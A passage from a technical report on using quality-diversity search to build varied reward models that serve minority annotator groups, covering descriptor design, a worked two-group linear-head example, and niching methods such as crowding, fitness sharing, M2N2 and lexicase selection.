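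An invented example shows how this could affect reward models. People can't compare reward models directly, so they would have to compare the responses each model ranks highest. Suppose a teenager asks a chatbot about contraception. One response gives the facts, a second gives the facts and suggests talking to a parent, and a third refuses and says to ask a parent. When judges are asked which of the other two responses the second is more like, 70% pick the first, because both inform the teenager. The other 30% pick the third, because both involve the parents.

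Let d be how much further the refusal is from the middle response than the factual one is. For values of d between −m and m, the average triplet loss is

0.7(m − d) + 0.3(m + d) = m − 0.4d.

The loss falls as d rises, so the best value is d = m, the full margin. Unanimous judges would produce the same gap, as would any majority above 50%. DivHF's loss would leave a smaller gap in the same direction. With either loss, the factual response and the middle one end up relatively close together. Two reward models that differ mainly in which of these two responses they prefer could then share a cell, although the difference matters a great deal to the 30%.

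QDHF's noise test doesn't show what happens when a minority of raters has its own idea of similarity. When Ding and colleagues flipped 20% of the arm judgments at random, the final archive's QD score fell from 56.4 to 35.4, still above the 31.8 of the version that collected all its judgments at the start. But random errors partly cancel out over many questions, and a minority's judgments wouldn't cancel out that way because they differ from the majority's consistently.

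Asking about one aspect of similarity at a time would help. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected about a million judgments of which of three images was the odd one out in a given respect, such as colour or pose. Images that match in one respect can differ in another, and a single similarity score hides this. A researcher could likewise ask which responses are most alike in how they treat parental authority. Someone still has to choose the aspects, though, and Wang, Nitzan and colleagues warn that their metric inherits the biases of an unrepresentative pool of annotators.

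More recent work on text also tends to use one shared standard. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) includes a measure in which a trained model judges whether two responses to a prompt are meaningfully distinct, and its verdict on each pair is the same for every user. No published successor to QDHF or DivHF appears to learn separate similarity axes for people who disagree. Doing so would require recording who made each similarity judgment.

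### Labels from a language model

A language model can replace the human judges. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (QDAIF, 2023) evolves short pieces of writing and prompts a language model with questions such as whether an opinion is positive or negative. The log probability of the answer gives the text's position on an axis from negative to positive. People still choose the axes, but they can describe them in plain language and don't have to label anything. To place a reward model in a niche, a language model could classify the reward model's top-ranked responses by the values they express.

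Human raters agreed reasonably well with QDAIF's labels. However, equal steps in log probability didn't correspond to equal changes in the text, so the researchers made the cells narrower towards the ends of each axis. Cells of equal width might have grouped texts that people would consider quite different.

Language models are also imperfect judges of similarity. In the odd-one-out study, two people agreed 67.5% of the time, while the best off-the-shelf model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people 58.4% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) found that a language model judging the diversity of content, form and perspective often rated low-quality text as less diverse. If the same happened with values, a model might classify an awkwardly written minority view as a poor version of a common one.

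*QD-Rec* (2026), which searches for varied recommendations, uses a language model to decide whether a candidate is new enough to enter the archive. The archive grew throughout the search, but its measured diversity barely changed after about the first 100 evaluations. The researchers think this is probably because the new entries differed from their neighbours but lay within the region the archive already covered. The size of such an archive is therefore a poor measure of the range of views in it.

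### Choosing the quality score

Scoring quality by pooled accuracy, the share of all annotators' comparisons that a reward model predicts correctly, favours the majority inside every cell. Suppose the people whose values match a cell make up 10% of annotators, and a change to the cell's reward model makes it ten percentage points more accurate for them and two points less accurate for everyone else. Pooled accuracy falls by 0.8 points, so the search rejects the change. After many such decisions, the models in different cells will differ on the axes that define the cells and follow the majority on everything else.

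A better score is how accurately a model predicts the choices of the annotators in its own cell. Researchers can place annotators on the same axes as the reward models by having them judge the same test pairs, then compare the models in each cell on its annotators' other choices. A cell with no annotators has no quality score and can stay empty, so the search doesn't optimize models for combinations of values that nobody in the sample holds.

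The drawback is that each cell has little data. Five annotators with 20 comparisons each provide 100 comparisons, so a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of at least four percentage points. If hundreds of candidates compete for a cell, part of the winner's score will be due to luck. Researchers therefore need one set of comparisons to place people in cells, another to choose between models, and a third, which the search never uses, to measure final accuracy.

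Consistency requires less human data, but it is a weak measure of quality. A reward model that gives each response a single score can't produce a cycle in which A ranks above B, B above C and C above A. Its ranking can still change when someone rewords a response without changing the meaning, and researchers can test for that. But a model that always scores the longer response higher might pass this test easily without representing anyone's values, so consistency is more useful for ruling models out than for choosing the best one.

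A shared minimum standard also rules out some models. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) uses a version of MAP-Elites that has a pass-or-fail success condition and prioritises passing solutions as parents. For reward models, the condition might be to rank accurate answers above false ones and coherent text above nonsense. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised methods can create echo chambers. Judging each model only by its own annotators carries this risk, which a shared standard would limit.

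A minimum standard written by the majority could exclude the minority before the search begins. If it treats every refusal of a borderline request as a failure, no model for people who prefer refusals can pass. One safeguard is to build the standard only from comparisons on which annotators from very different backgrounds agree. Filtering for unanimity is harmful when choosing the axes, but it is appropriate here. The robotics paper describes choosing the success condition, quality score and descriptor together as the main difficulty in designing such a search. The same difficulty arises with reward models, because the quality score or the minimum standard determines how the search treats any value that the descriptor leaves out.

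### How the cells multiply

Adding axes makes the descriptor less likely to miss a value conflict, but it also multiplies the cells. Six value axes with ten ranges each make a million cells. If testing one reward model took a minute, testing one candidate per cell would take a single machine almost two years. Even if each of the 15,000 people in the five-country survey fell in a different cell, they would occupy only 1.5% of the cells.

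Current searches use far fewer cells. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) uses a 50-by-50 grid, or 2,500 cells, and *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) measures coverage with 512 or 1,024 cells. Splitting each of six axes into two ranges would make only 64 cells, but a mild traditionalist and a strict one would then usually fall in the same cell.

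Designers can instead fix the number of cells by choosing a set of centres and assigning each solution to the nearest one. The cells then get larger as axes are added. With 1,000 cells, each cell spans about 3% of each axis when there are two axes and about a third when there are six. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis point out that large cells also make exploration harder, because a small change to a parent rarely produces offspring in a different cell.

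Their own method, SQUAD, has no cells. It keeps a fixed number of solutions and maximises their total quality minus a penalty for each pair that is too similar:

Σ f_i − Σ √(f_i f_j) · exp(−‖b_i − b_j‖² / γ²).

The second sum runs over pairs of solutions, f is quality, b is the descriptor, and γ sets how far apart solutions need to be. Two identical models with a quality of 0.8 incur a penalty of 0.8, so the duplicate adds nothing to the total. At a distance of γ, the penalty falls to about 0.29. In tests on a mathematical benchmark, two methods that assign solutions to a fixed set of centres did slightly better than SQUAD with 4 axes. SQUAD led with 8 and 16 axes, although its lead over one of the two methods on QD score was not statistically significant.

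SQUAD needs quality scores and descriptors that change smoothly with the model's weights. A count of how often a reward model prefers the traditional response jumps whenever a ranking flips, so a developer could replace it with the model's average Bradley-Terry probability of preferring that response, which changes smoothly. SQUAD still spreads solutions across the whole space, including regions where nobody's values lie. A developer could instead use a fixed set of cells centred where annotators cluster, so that the number of cells depends on the number of clusters rather than the number of axes. The archive would then have no cells for people unlike anyone in the sample.

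## A search worked through with two groups of annotators

An example with two annotator groups is simple enough to solve exactly. It shows where a search over reward models starts, which cells it can fill and what it requires. The example is invented, and no one has run it as an experiment.

### The set-up

Each reward model in the example is a linear head on a frozen language model. The language model turns a prompt and response into an embedding φ, here a list of 2,048 numbers. The head is a list θ of 2,048 weights, and the score is

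r = θ·φ,

which means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Halpern and colleagues describe training only this last layer as common practice. When the head compares two responses, only the difference between their embeddings, z = φ(y1) − φ(y2), matters. The head prefers y1 if θ·z is positive. Doubling every weight changes no ranking, so a head's rankings depend only on the direction in which θ points.

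Suppose 70% of annotators belong to group A and always choose the response that scores higher along a direction a. The other 30% belong to group B and do the same along a perpendicular direction b. Suppose too that the differences z point equally often in every direction. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also gives each type of person a linear reward, but people in that paper sometimes choose the response they score lower.

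Under that last assumption, Vijaykumar and Reich (2022), in *Classification as Direction Recovery*, prove that two linear classifiers disagree in proportion to the angle between them. In the plane that contains both directions, each head draws a line through the origin and prefers y1 on one side of it. If the directions are α degrees apart, so are the lines. The heads disagree only when z falls in one of the two wedges between the lines, which take up 2α of the 360 degrees. Therefore

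agreement = 1 − α/180°.

Heads that point the same way always agree, opposite heads never do, and perpendicular heads agree half the time. The heads for groups A and B are perpendicular, so the two groups make the same choice on half of all comparisons.

### What pooled training finds

A head that lies between the two directions, α degrees from a, is 90° − α from b. Its accuracy on everyone's comparisons is

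0.7(1 − α/180°) + 0.3(1 − (90° − α)/180°) = 0.85 − 0.4α/180°.

Pooled accuracy is 85% at a and falls steadily to 65% at b. A search that kept only the head with the highest pooled accuracy would end at a, which predicts group B's choices no better than chance.

Bradley-Terry training on the pooled comparisons leaves θ pointing in a different direction, along 0.7a + 0.3b. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang et al., 2025) gives the gradient for a linear head. Each comparison moves θ along z, the difference between the chosen and the rejected embedding, with weight 1 − σ(θ·z). At θ = 0 all the weights are equal. Group A's differences average to the direction a, because their components perpendicular to a cancel, and group B's average to b in the same way, so the first update is along 0.7a + 0.3b. Further training lengthens θ but doesn't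 turn it, since the differences are spread evenly around it.

That direction is arctan(0.3/0.7), or about 23°, from a. The pooled head agrees with group A on 87% of comparisons and with group B on 63%. Its pooled accuracy is 80%, lower than the pure A head's. It matches both groups whenever they agree. When they disagree, it matches A 74% of the time, and matches B only if B's score gap is more than 7/3 times as large as A's. *PEBS* (2026) makes the general point that pooled training fits an average rater who matches no individual annotator.

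### Which cells the search can fill

Now let the descriptor be a head's agreement with group A and its agreement with group B, each divided into ten ranges. This makes 100 cells. Any head of length 1 has a part cos α along a, a part cos β along b, and a remainder perpendicular to both. The squared length of the remainder is 1 − cos²α − cos²β, which can't be negative. If p and q are the agreement rates with A and B, this limit becomes

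|p − 50%| + |q − 50%| ≤ 50%.

On the grid, the heads that satisfy it form a diamond covering half the area. Its corners are the pure A head, the pure B head and their opposites. No head can agree with both groups all the time, so the top right cell stays empty. The diamond touches 60 of the 100 cells, so even a perfect search would reach only 60% cell coverage.

Only 15 of the diamond's 60 cells hold heads that agree with both groups more often than chance. Heads in the other 45 agree with at least one group less often than chance. At the centre of the diamond, where both agreement rates are 50%, the heads' choices are unrelated to either group's.

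The search starts at that centre. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that two random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, the angle between them has a standard deviation of about 1/√d radians around 90°, according to a lemma in *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010). With 2,048 dimensions this is 1.3°, or 0.7 percentage points of agreement, so a random head would have to be 14 standard deviations from the average to agree with group A on 60% of comparisons. If the search begins with 1,000 random heads, they all land in the four cells around the centre, and MAP-Elites keeps only four of them.

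### Mutations and replacements

Suppose the quality score is pooled accuracy, 0.7p + 0.3q. These five candidates come from different points in an invented run:

| Agreement with A | Agreement with B | Pooled accuracy | Score of the cell's occupant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.6% | 50.4% | 51.2% | 50.9% | Replaces it |
| 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.1% | 51.2% | Discarded |
| 60.0% | 52.0% | 57.6% | Empty cell | Stored |
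| 95.0% | 54.0% | 82.7% | 81.6% | Replaces it |
| 51.0% | 98.0% | 65.1% | 68.6% | Discarded |

The second candidate loses to the first although it is better for group B. The third fills an empty cell after many small steps away from the centre. The fifth matches group B almost perfectly, but it loses to the occupant of its cell, which agrees with A on 59% of comparisons and with B on 91% and so has higher pooled accuracy. A nearly pure B head can still keep a place one cell to the left, because the boundary between those cells happens to lie at 50% agreement with A. If each axis had eleven ranges, 50% would fall in the middle of a range, and a compromise head would replace the pure B head.

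Random mutation makes slow progress in 2,048 dimensions because almost all of each change is perpendicular to both a and b. Even a search toward a alone, with the optimal mutation size at every step and exact measurements of agreement, would need about 19,000 mutations to reach 95% agreement. MAP-Elites also divides its mutations among many parents.

Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space*, describe the same difficulty in a benchmark where each axis of the grid is a weighted sum of many parameters. Random solutions crowd towards the middle, more tightly as the number of parameters grows, and mutations of a fixed size struggle to reach the edges. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Differentiable Quality Diversity*, ran a version with 1,000 parameters for 10,000 iterations:

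| How the search makes new solutions | Cells filled |
|---|---|
| Random mutation (standard MAP-Elites) | 1.17% |
| Random mutation, plus steps along the gradient of quality | 1.67% |
| Random mutation, plus steps along the line between two stored solutions | 14.32% |
| Steps along the gradients of quality and descriptors | 92.09% |
| The same gradients, with step sizes that adapt | 100% |

Moving along the line between two stored solutions helps because the difference between them is more likely than a random mutation to lie in a direction that matters. The last two candidates in the invented run would have to come from such steps, since a single random mutation could hardly move a head so far. On one benchmark, gradients of quality alone barely helped, but gradients of the descriptors solved the problem. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis likewise found that methods using descriptor gradients did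 much better on this kind of benchmark. It is the closest published test to a search over reward heads, where only the direction of θ counts, though the two aren't identical.

Real embeddings may be easier to search than the example suggests. Luo and colleagues combined 100 random heads on a 2-billion-parameter reward model. For each attribute, such as humour or scientific rigour, they used five comparisons to weight the heads. The better of two kinds of random head reached an average accuracy of 85%, compared with 71% for a single trained head. In the example, even the best combination of 100 random heads would agree with group A on only about 57% of comparisons. Useful differences between real responses therefore probably lie in far fewer than 2,048 directions. If the search were limited to the right 100 directions, the ideal climb would take about 900 mutations.

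*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* shows how much the choice of search space can affect what a search finds. In its test with a robot and a cube, mutating raw network weights found almost only ways to slide the cube along the table, while searches that used a pretrained behaviour model filled nearly the whole grid.

### The cost of scoring a million heads

Linear heads take so little compute that even an inefficient search is practical. The language model processes each response only once, because its weights never change. Scoring one difference takes 2,048 multiplications and about as many additions, so scoring a million heads on 10,000 comparisons takes about 4 × 10¹³ operations. A graphics processor (GPU) that performs ten trillion operations a second would finish in about four seconds, ignoring the time to move data. A laptop that performs 100 billion a second would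 need about seven minutes.

Computing the embeddings takes longer. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that six million passes through a 2-billion-parameter model can take more than 100 hours on an older GPU. At that rate, the 20,000 responses in 10,000 comparisons take at least 20 minutes. If each candidate were a LoRA adapter instead, each would produce different embeddings, and the search would have to repeat those passes for every candidate. A million candidates would take one GPU about 38 years.

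Scoring a policy takes even more computation, because the policy has to write text. A 2-billion-parameter model needs roughly four billion operations per token (a word or part of a word), so writing 256 responses of 200 tokens each takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. Testing one policy once therefore takes five times as much arithmetic as scoring the million heads. *EvoPref*, which evolves policies, scores each adapter on a batch of 256 examples in every generation.

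The saving comes with a limit, because a head can use only the information that the frozen embeddings already contain. Sun and colleagues trained small models (neural networks and decision trees) on stored embeddings and compared them with fine-tuned language models. The small models matched the fine-tuned ones on a harmlessness dataset but did worse than a 2-billion-parameter model on a helpfulness dataset. If the embeddings don't separate the responses that two groups disagree about, no search over heads can find either group's reward model.

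### Two regressions instead of a search

A strong objection to this search is that it is unnecessary. The descriptor measures agreement with groups A and B, so the developer must already know which comparisons came from which group, and can fit one Bradley-Terry head to A's comparisons and another to B's. With enough data, the first gradient step for each head already points along a or b. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) similarly concludes that, for linear heads on frozen models, the embeddings limit what a head can learn and the choice of comparisons sets the direction of its reward.

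Each fit is an ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* notes that without such a penalty, the weights grow without limit when some direction explains every choice perfectly, as happens for both groups here. On the same type of GPU, Sun and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 samples in 33 seconds and a LoRA adapter on a 2-billion-parameter model in 4,755 seconds.

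The two fitted heads also make the rest of the archive redundant. To build a head at angles α and β from the two groups' directions, the developer can write

θ = a cos α + b cos β + u √(1 − cos²α − cos²β),

where u is any direction of length 1 perpendicular to both. For 80% agreement with A and 60% with B, the angles are 36° and 72°, so θ = 0.81a + 0.31b + 0.5u. Every reachable cell can have an occupant without a single mutation. Mouret and Clune themselves say that MAP-Elites is unnecessary when it is possible to move directly through the space of features.

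Regression does need enough comparisons. A simple estimate of b adds up the differences between the embeddings B's members chose and those they rejected. If each of the d numbers in a difference varies independently with a standard normal distribution, the angle between this sum and b after n comparisons is about

arctan √(πd / 2n).

With 2,048 dimensions and 3,000 comparisons from group B, the estimate is 46° off and agrees with B only 74% of the time. The estimate from group A's 7,000 comparisons agrees with A 81% of the time. If the useful differences lie in 100 known directions, agreement rises to 93% for B and 95% for A. A well-chosen penalty does at least as well as this simple sum. An evolutionary search is also limited by the shortage of data because it scores its heads on the same comparisons, and more mutations don't add information about the groups' preferences.

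An experiment on real language models produced specialists by gradient training, without any search, which supports training them directly. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) adapted two datasets so that some preferences were rare. They trained a personalised reward model on everyone's comparisons, then continued ordinary Bradley-Terry training on the minority's alone. On one dataset, accuracy rose from 70% to 87% for the minority and fell from 89% to 74% for the majority. On the other, it rose by 13 percentage points for the minority and fell from 78% to 49% for the majority, close to the 50% that the example predicts for perpendicular groups.

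Groups can conflict more sharply than in the example. Zhao and colleagues trained a standard model on the second dataset's pooled comparisons, and it predicted only 31% of the minority's choices. When two groups' preferences are perpendicular, pooled training never does worse than chance for either group.

### When a search could still help

The case for regression weakens when nobody knows the groups. One person's 20 comparisons are far too few to fit 2,048 weights. By the formula above, the fitted head would agree with that person on only about 53% of new comparisons. Choosing from a set of ready-made heads takes much less data, so an archive could be useful even if no one knew in advance whom each head would suit. However, the search would need different axes, such as agreement with hand-written test pairs about tradition or autonomy. If group B's direction were perpendicular to all of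 those axes, the descriptor would not steer the search towards it.

A search also has to outperform methods that need less computation to make varied heads. Luo and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the differences between chosen and rejected embeddings. This produces as many heads as there are dimensions, with no search and no group labels. Using five comparisons per attribute to weight the top 100 heads gave 90% accuracy, compared with 71% for the single head and 85% for the random heads. However, they tested attributes of responses rather than groups of people. The method also depends on the differences varying more in some directions than others, so it couldn't pick out a or b in the example.

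Search can't make up for missing annotator identities either. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without them, no method in a broad class that includes ordinary regression can reliably estimate how much preferences vary between people. The example is easier because the assumption that each group follows one straight direction would be enough to tell the groups apart.

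Search has a clearer advantage when the goal has no gradient. For example, a developer might want heads whose highest-scoring response, out of 100 candidates, is one that people judge acceptable. A small change in θ usually leaves the top response the same and occasionally switches it to another, so there is no gradient to follow, but MAP-Elites can still use the verdict on each head's top response. Collecting verdicts can cost far more than the computation. Sun and colleagues put the price of judging one method on 2,000 test samples with GPT-3.5, a commercial language model, at $20. At that price, fresh judgments for a million heads would cost $20 million, so the developer would have to collect verdicts on a fixed set of responses once and reuse them for every head.

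## How specialists survive or disappear during the search

A search that finds a good reward model for a minority can still lose it. Archives have limited room, so storing a new member often requires deleting an old one, and specialists survive only if the deletion rule keeps them. In the previous section's example, the pure B head predicts 65% of all annotators' choices and the pure A head predicts 85%. A search that kept the 20 heads with the highest pooled accuracy would fill its archive with near-copies of the A head.

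Even equally good solutions can disappear this way. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) reviews proofs about a test problem with two peaks. Each solution is a string of n bits, and its score is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger, so the all-ones and all-zeros strings are both perfect. The basic algorithm makes a slightly changed copy of a random member, then deletes the worst member. If the population is small relative to n, copies of whichever perfect string appears first usually take over before the other appears. Reaching the other then requires flipping all n bits at once. Banning exact duplicates doesn't prevent this, because near-duplicates take over instead.

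### Protected cells and crowding

In MAP-Elites, a head competes only with heads in the same cell, so group A's heads can't displace group B's head as long as the descriptor puts them in different cells. For the same reason, a cell where every head performs poorly still keeps its best one.

In crowding, new solutions compete with members that resemble them, so the method needs no grid. *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited* (Sareni and Krähenbühl, 1998) describes the original version, in which a new solution replaces the most similar member of a small random sample. If the sample contains nothing similar, the new solution replaces an unrelated member, and such errors limited the method's success. In deterministic crowding, each new solution competes with its own parent instead. On the two-peak problem, each of μ members then climbs independently and is equally likely to reach either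 peak. According to Sudholt, the final population contains both peaks with probability at least 1 − 2^(1−μ), or 99.8% for ten members.

That guarantee would not help group B if the quality score were pooled accuracy, because all the members would drift to its only peak, at a. A developer could restore the second peak by scoring each head on whichever group it serves better, but would have to know the groups.

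NSGA-II, a popular algorithm for problems with several objectives, uses crowding differently:

1. Score every member on each objective separately, here agreement with A and agreement with B.
2. Find the members that no other member dominates. One member dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. These members form the first front. Remove them and repeat to get the second front, and so on.
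3. Fill the next population one front at a time, until a front is too big for the remaining places.
4. Sort that front by each objective. For each member, take the gap between its two neighbours, divide it by the front's whole range, and add up the results. This sum is the member's crowding distance. Members at either end of a ranking get an infinite distance.
5. Delete the members with the smallest distances.

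Suppose five heads form one front, and their agreement rates with groups A and B are 100/50, 95/55, 93/57, 75/75 and 50/100. The pure A and B heads are safe because they are at the ends. The neighbours of the 95/55 head are 7 points apart on both objectives, out of a range of 50, so its crowding distance is 0.14 + 0.14 = 0.28. The other two middle heads have distances of 0.80 and 1.72. If one head must be removed, the algorithm deletes the 95/55 head because its distance is the smallest. The B head survives however small group B is, because the calculation doesn't use the number of people behind each objective.

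Crowding distance becomes unreliable with three or more objectives. Zheng and Doerr (2022) give an example with four in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*. One solution scores 100 on every objective, and its scores differ from those of any other solution by more than 200 in total. But on each of the first two objectives, one pair of solutions scores 99 and 101, and on each of the last two, another pair does. Crowding distance is calculated from a separate ranking for each objective, and the isolated solution has close neighbours in all of them. Its crowding distance is therefore small, and the search is likely to discard it. A search that scores reward models on four annotator groups could lose a distinctive model in the same way.

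Zheng, Gao and Doerr (2024), in *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II*, fix this by measuring distance on all objectives at once. They prove that, with a large enough population, their version never loses any of the best possible trade-offs it has found. It also quickly solves test problems with three or more objectives on which the original NSGA-II needs exponentially many steps.

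### Splitting the credit

Fitness sharing divides a member's score by the number of members that resemble it. Very similar members count almost fully, and members beyond a chosen distance don't count at all. Sareni and Krähenbühl call the choice of this distance the method's major flaw, because it requires knowing how far apart the good solutions are. Sudholt describes another problem, in which a cluster that produces many offspring at once can lower its members' scores so much that they all die out.

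Suppose a developer applied fitness sharing to the heads in the example, using pooled accuracy and treating perpendicular heads as unrelated. A single A head would score 85, but two copies would score 42.5 each. A head perpendicular to both groups' directions predicts 50% of choices by chance, so it would score higher than the second copy. The B head, with 65, would stay in the archive, but an archive of 20 could hold one A head, one B head and 18 heads that match neither group.

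Implicit fitness sharing avoids this by splitting the credit for each data point among the members that get it right. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, use it in an algorithm called M2N2, short for Model Merging of Natural Niches. A member θ earns

Σ_j c_j · s(x_j | θ) / (z_j + ε), where z_j = Σ_k s(x_j | θ_k).

Here s(x_j | θ) is the member's score on data point x_j, z_j is the total score of all members on that point, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The capacity c_j is the most credit the point can give. It is 1 for right-or-wrong answers, so if ten members solve a point, each gets a tenth of the credit. Nobody has to define similarity or label groups, which matters most when a developer doesn't know who disagrees with whom.

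In the example below, shared credit gives each group places in proportion to its share of the data. There are 100 comparisons, 70 from group A and 30 from group B, and we assume for now that each specialist predicts only its own group's choices. With 14 A specialists and 6 B specialists, each gets 5 points, since 70/14 = 30/6. If the number of B specialists drops to 3, each gets 10 points, while the 17 A specialists get about 4 each. A new B specialist will then displace an A specialist, and this continues until the split is back to 14 and 6.

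The groups in the example agree on half of all comparisons. Those 50 comparisons add the same amount to every specialist's score, and the contested ones still split 35 to 15, so the balance between specialists doesn't change. However, on contested comparisons alone, an A head with all its rankings reversed predicts group B's choices perfectly and scores as well as a real B head. It fails on every comparison where the groups agree, so a developer who trained only on contested comparisons couldn't tell the two heads apart.

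Overlap causes more trouble when specialists differ in quality. Horn (1997) found in *The Nature of Niching* that sharing usually keeps two overlapping niches occupied, even under strong selection. The balance weakens gradually as the overlap and the difference in quality grow, and past a certain boundary only one type survives. A poorly trained minority model that mostly duplicates the majority's correct answers could cross that boundary and disappear.

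### What M2N2 kept and what it merged away

M2N2 creates new models by merging pairs from its archive. It first picks a parent that receives a lot of credit, then favours a partner that does well where the first does badly, especially on data points that few other members solve. It then picks a random split point in the list of weights and a random mixing ratio, and blends the parents in opposite proportions on either side of the split. The new model enters the archive if it receives more credit than the worst member.

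Abrantes and colleagues first evolved small neural networks to recognise the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard image dataset. They compared an M2N2 archive of 20 networks with a plain genetic algorithm of the same size and with MAP-Elites, whose 100 cells were defined by accuracy on odd and on even digits. They ran each method ten times and tracked the archive's coverage and entropy. Coverage was the share of training images that at least one network labelled correctly, which is union coverage applied to images. Entropy measured how evenly the networks split between right and wrong answers on each image. It is 0 when all are right or all are wrong, and 1 when half are right.

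| Method | Coverage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| M2N2 | Rose quickly and stayed high | Rose sharply, then fell gradually as weak networks died out |
| MAP-Elites | Never became high | Kept rising |
| Plain genetic algorithm | Fell early | Dropped sharply |

MAP-Elites had five times as many places as M2N2 but covered fewer images, because it kept networks that were bad at both odd and even digits. Its rising entropy shows that an archive can become more varied without covering more images. M2N2 also produced by far the most accurate single network of the merging methods. When the researchers weakened the competition for credit, the search improved faster at first but settled on worse networks.

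As with the coin-flippers earlier, chance alone produces high coverage. Twenty random networks would produce at least one correct label for 87.8% of the images. The comparison between the three methods is still meaningful because they all used the same images.

The researchers then merged two seven-billion-weight language models. WizardMath specialises in mathematics, and AgentEvol in acting as an agent, for example on a simulated shopping site. Each method could test candidates 1,000 times. The scores below are for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and WebShop, the shopping test. The merged models' scores are averages of three runs.

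| Model or method | GSM8K | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 74.22 | 0.00 | 37.11 |
| AgentEvol | 6.29 | 88.88 | 47.59 |
| M2N2 | 40.16 | 86.81 | 63.49 |
| MAP-Elites | 36.72 | 83.57 | 60.14 |
| Plain genetic algorithm | 32.20 | 87.91 | 60.05 |
| CMA-ES, which tunes one mixing ratio per layer | 47.19 | 50.93 | 49.06 |

M2N2 had the best average, but its merged model lost almost half of the mathematics specialist's score. Choosing the right specialist for each task would average 81.55. The merged model resembles a compromise reward model that serves one group almost perfectly and the other poorly. A developer who wants to cover disagreement should therefore keep the whole archive, not just its best merged model. M2N2 keeps varied members during the search, and its coverage stayed high in this experiment too, but it uses them mainly to build one strong model.

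A third experiment merged image generators. Their scores on each image were close together, so splitting the credit barely rewarded those that did better. Abrantes and colleagues therefore subtracted the archive's worst score on each image before dividing the credit. Reward models that output probabilities would face the same problem. If an A head gives a contested choice a probability of 0.55 and a B head gives it 0.45, they earn almost the same credit although they rank the responses in opposite orders. Subtracting the worst score, or counting only right and wrong rankings, would widen the gap in credit.

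### Lexicase selection

Lexicase selection never adds up scores at all. It picks each parent as follows:

1. Put the test cases in random order.
2. Keep only the members that do best on the first case.
3. Among those, keep only the ones that do best on the next case, and continue until one member is left.
4. If the cases run out first, choose at random among the remaining members.

Lexicase selection shuffles the test cases each time it picks a parent, so the case that comes first varies. In *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection*, La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues (2017) calculate the selection probabilities for an example with five programs and four test cases. They compare lexicase selection with tournament selection, which here draws two programs at random and keeps the one with the lower average error.

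| Program | Errors on the four cases | Average error | Chosen by lexicase | Chosen by tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 4, 2 | 2.5 | 25% | 28% |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2.5 | 0% | 28% |
| 3 | 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.75 | 33% | 12% |
| 4 | 0, 2, 5, 5 | 3.0 | 21% | 4% |
| 5 | 0, 3, 5, 2 | 2.5 | 21% | 28% |

Program 3 is the only one with the lowest error on the third case, so it wins whenever that case comes first. Program 4 has the worst average error, but lexicase selects it five times as often as tournament selection does because it has zero error on the first case. Program 2 is tied for the best average but never wins, because another program always beats it on a later case.

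In *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019) tested whether choosing such specialists helps a search. They evolved programs to solve eight exercises from introductory programming courses, using populations of 1,000 for up to 300 generations. Before choosing parents, they ranked the programs by total error and kept the best 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, depending on the run. This filter removes specialists with high total error before lexicase selection can choose them. For comparison, they applied the same filter before tournament selection with seven programs per tournament.

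Stricter filtering led to significantly fewer successful runs on all eight problems with lexicase, but made no significant difference on any of them with tournament selection. Without the filter, lexicase took 7.9% of its parents from the worse half of the population, compared with 3.3% for tournament selection. This small share of parents therefore seems to have had a large effect on lexicase's success. The filter also shrank the pool of possible parents, but it did so under both methods, so the smaller pool alone probably doesn't explain the result.

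Filtering also reduced diversity, measured as the share of distinct behaviours in the population, on seven of the eight problems. On the eighth, where the task is to average a list of numbers, removing the worst members raised diversity, but the search still found fewer solutions. Diversity alone therefore can't explain the benefit of specialists.

Each programming exercise has a solution that passes every test, and specialists helped the search reach it. In a value conflict, no reward model can satisfy both group A and group B, so the specialists are themselves the goal. The experiment is still a warning against requiring a minimum pooled accuracy before choosing parents. A developer who did so would be applying the same filter, and the B head, at 65%, would be among the first removed.

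### How large a population a minority needs

All of these experiments used tasks with correct answers. Applying their rules to annotators is an inference that nobody appears to have tested, but the arithmetic gives a sense of scale.

Under shared credit, consider a group that supplies a share p of the data and has one specialist among K members. That specialist earns p, and the other K − 1 members split the remaining 1 − p. The specialist earns more than they do if

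p > (1 − p)/(K − 1), which means K > 1/p.

To reliably keep one specialist, a group with 30% of the data needs an archive of 4, and a group with 5% needs 21. M2N2's archive of 20 would therefore be slightly too small for a 5% group.

This minimum assumes that the search always deletes the lowest-scoring member. Butz, Goldberg and colleagues analyse a different case in *Problem Solution Sustenance in XCS*, a rule-learning system that reproduces rules whenever their niche comes up and deletes rules roughly at random. The number of rules in a niche then varies by chance. If the niche comes up with probability p, a population of N has no rules for it with probability (1 − p)^N, which is 36% for p = 5% and N = 20. At the same p, the population needs 59 members, or about 3/p, to have at least one specialist 95% of the time.

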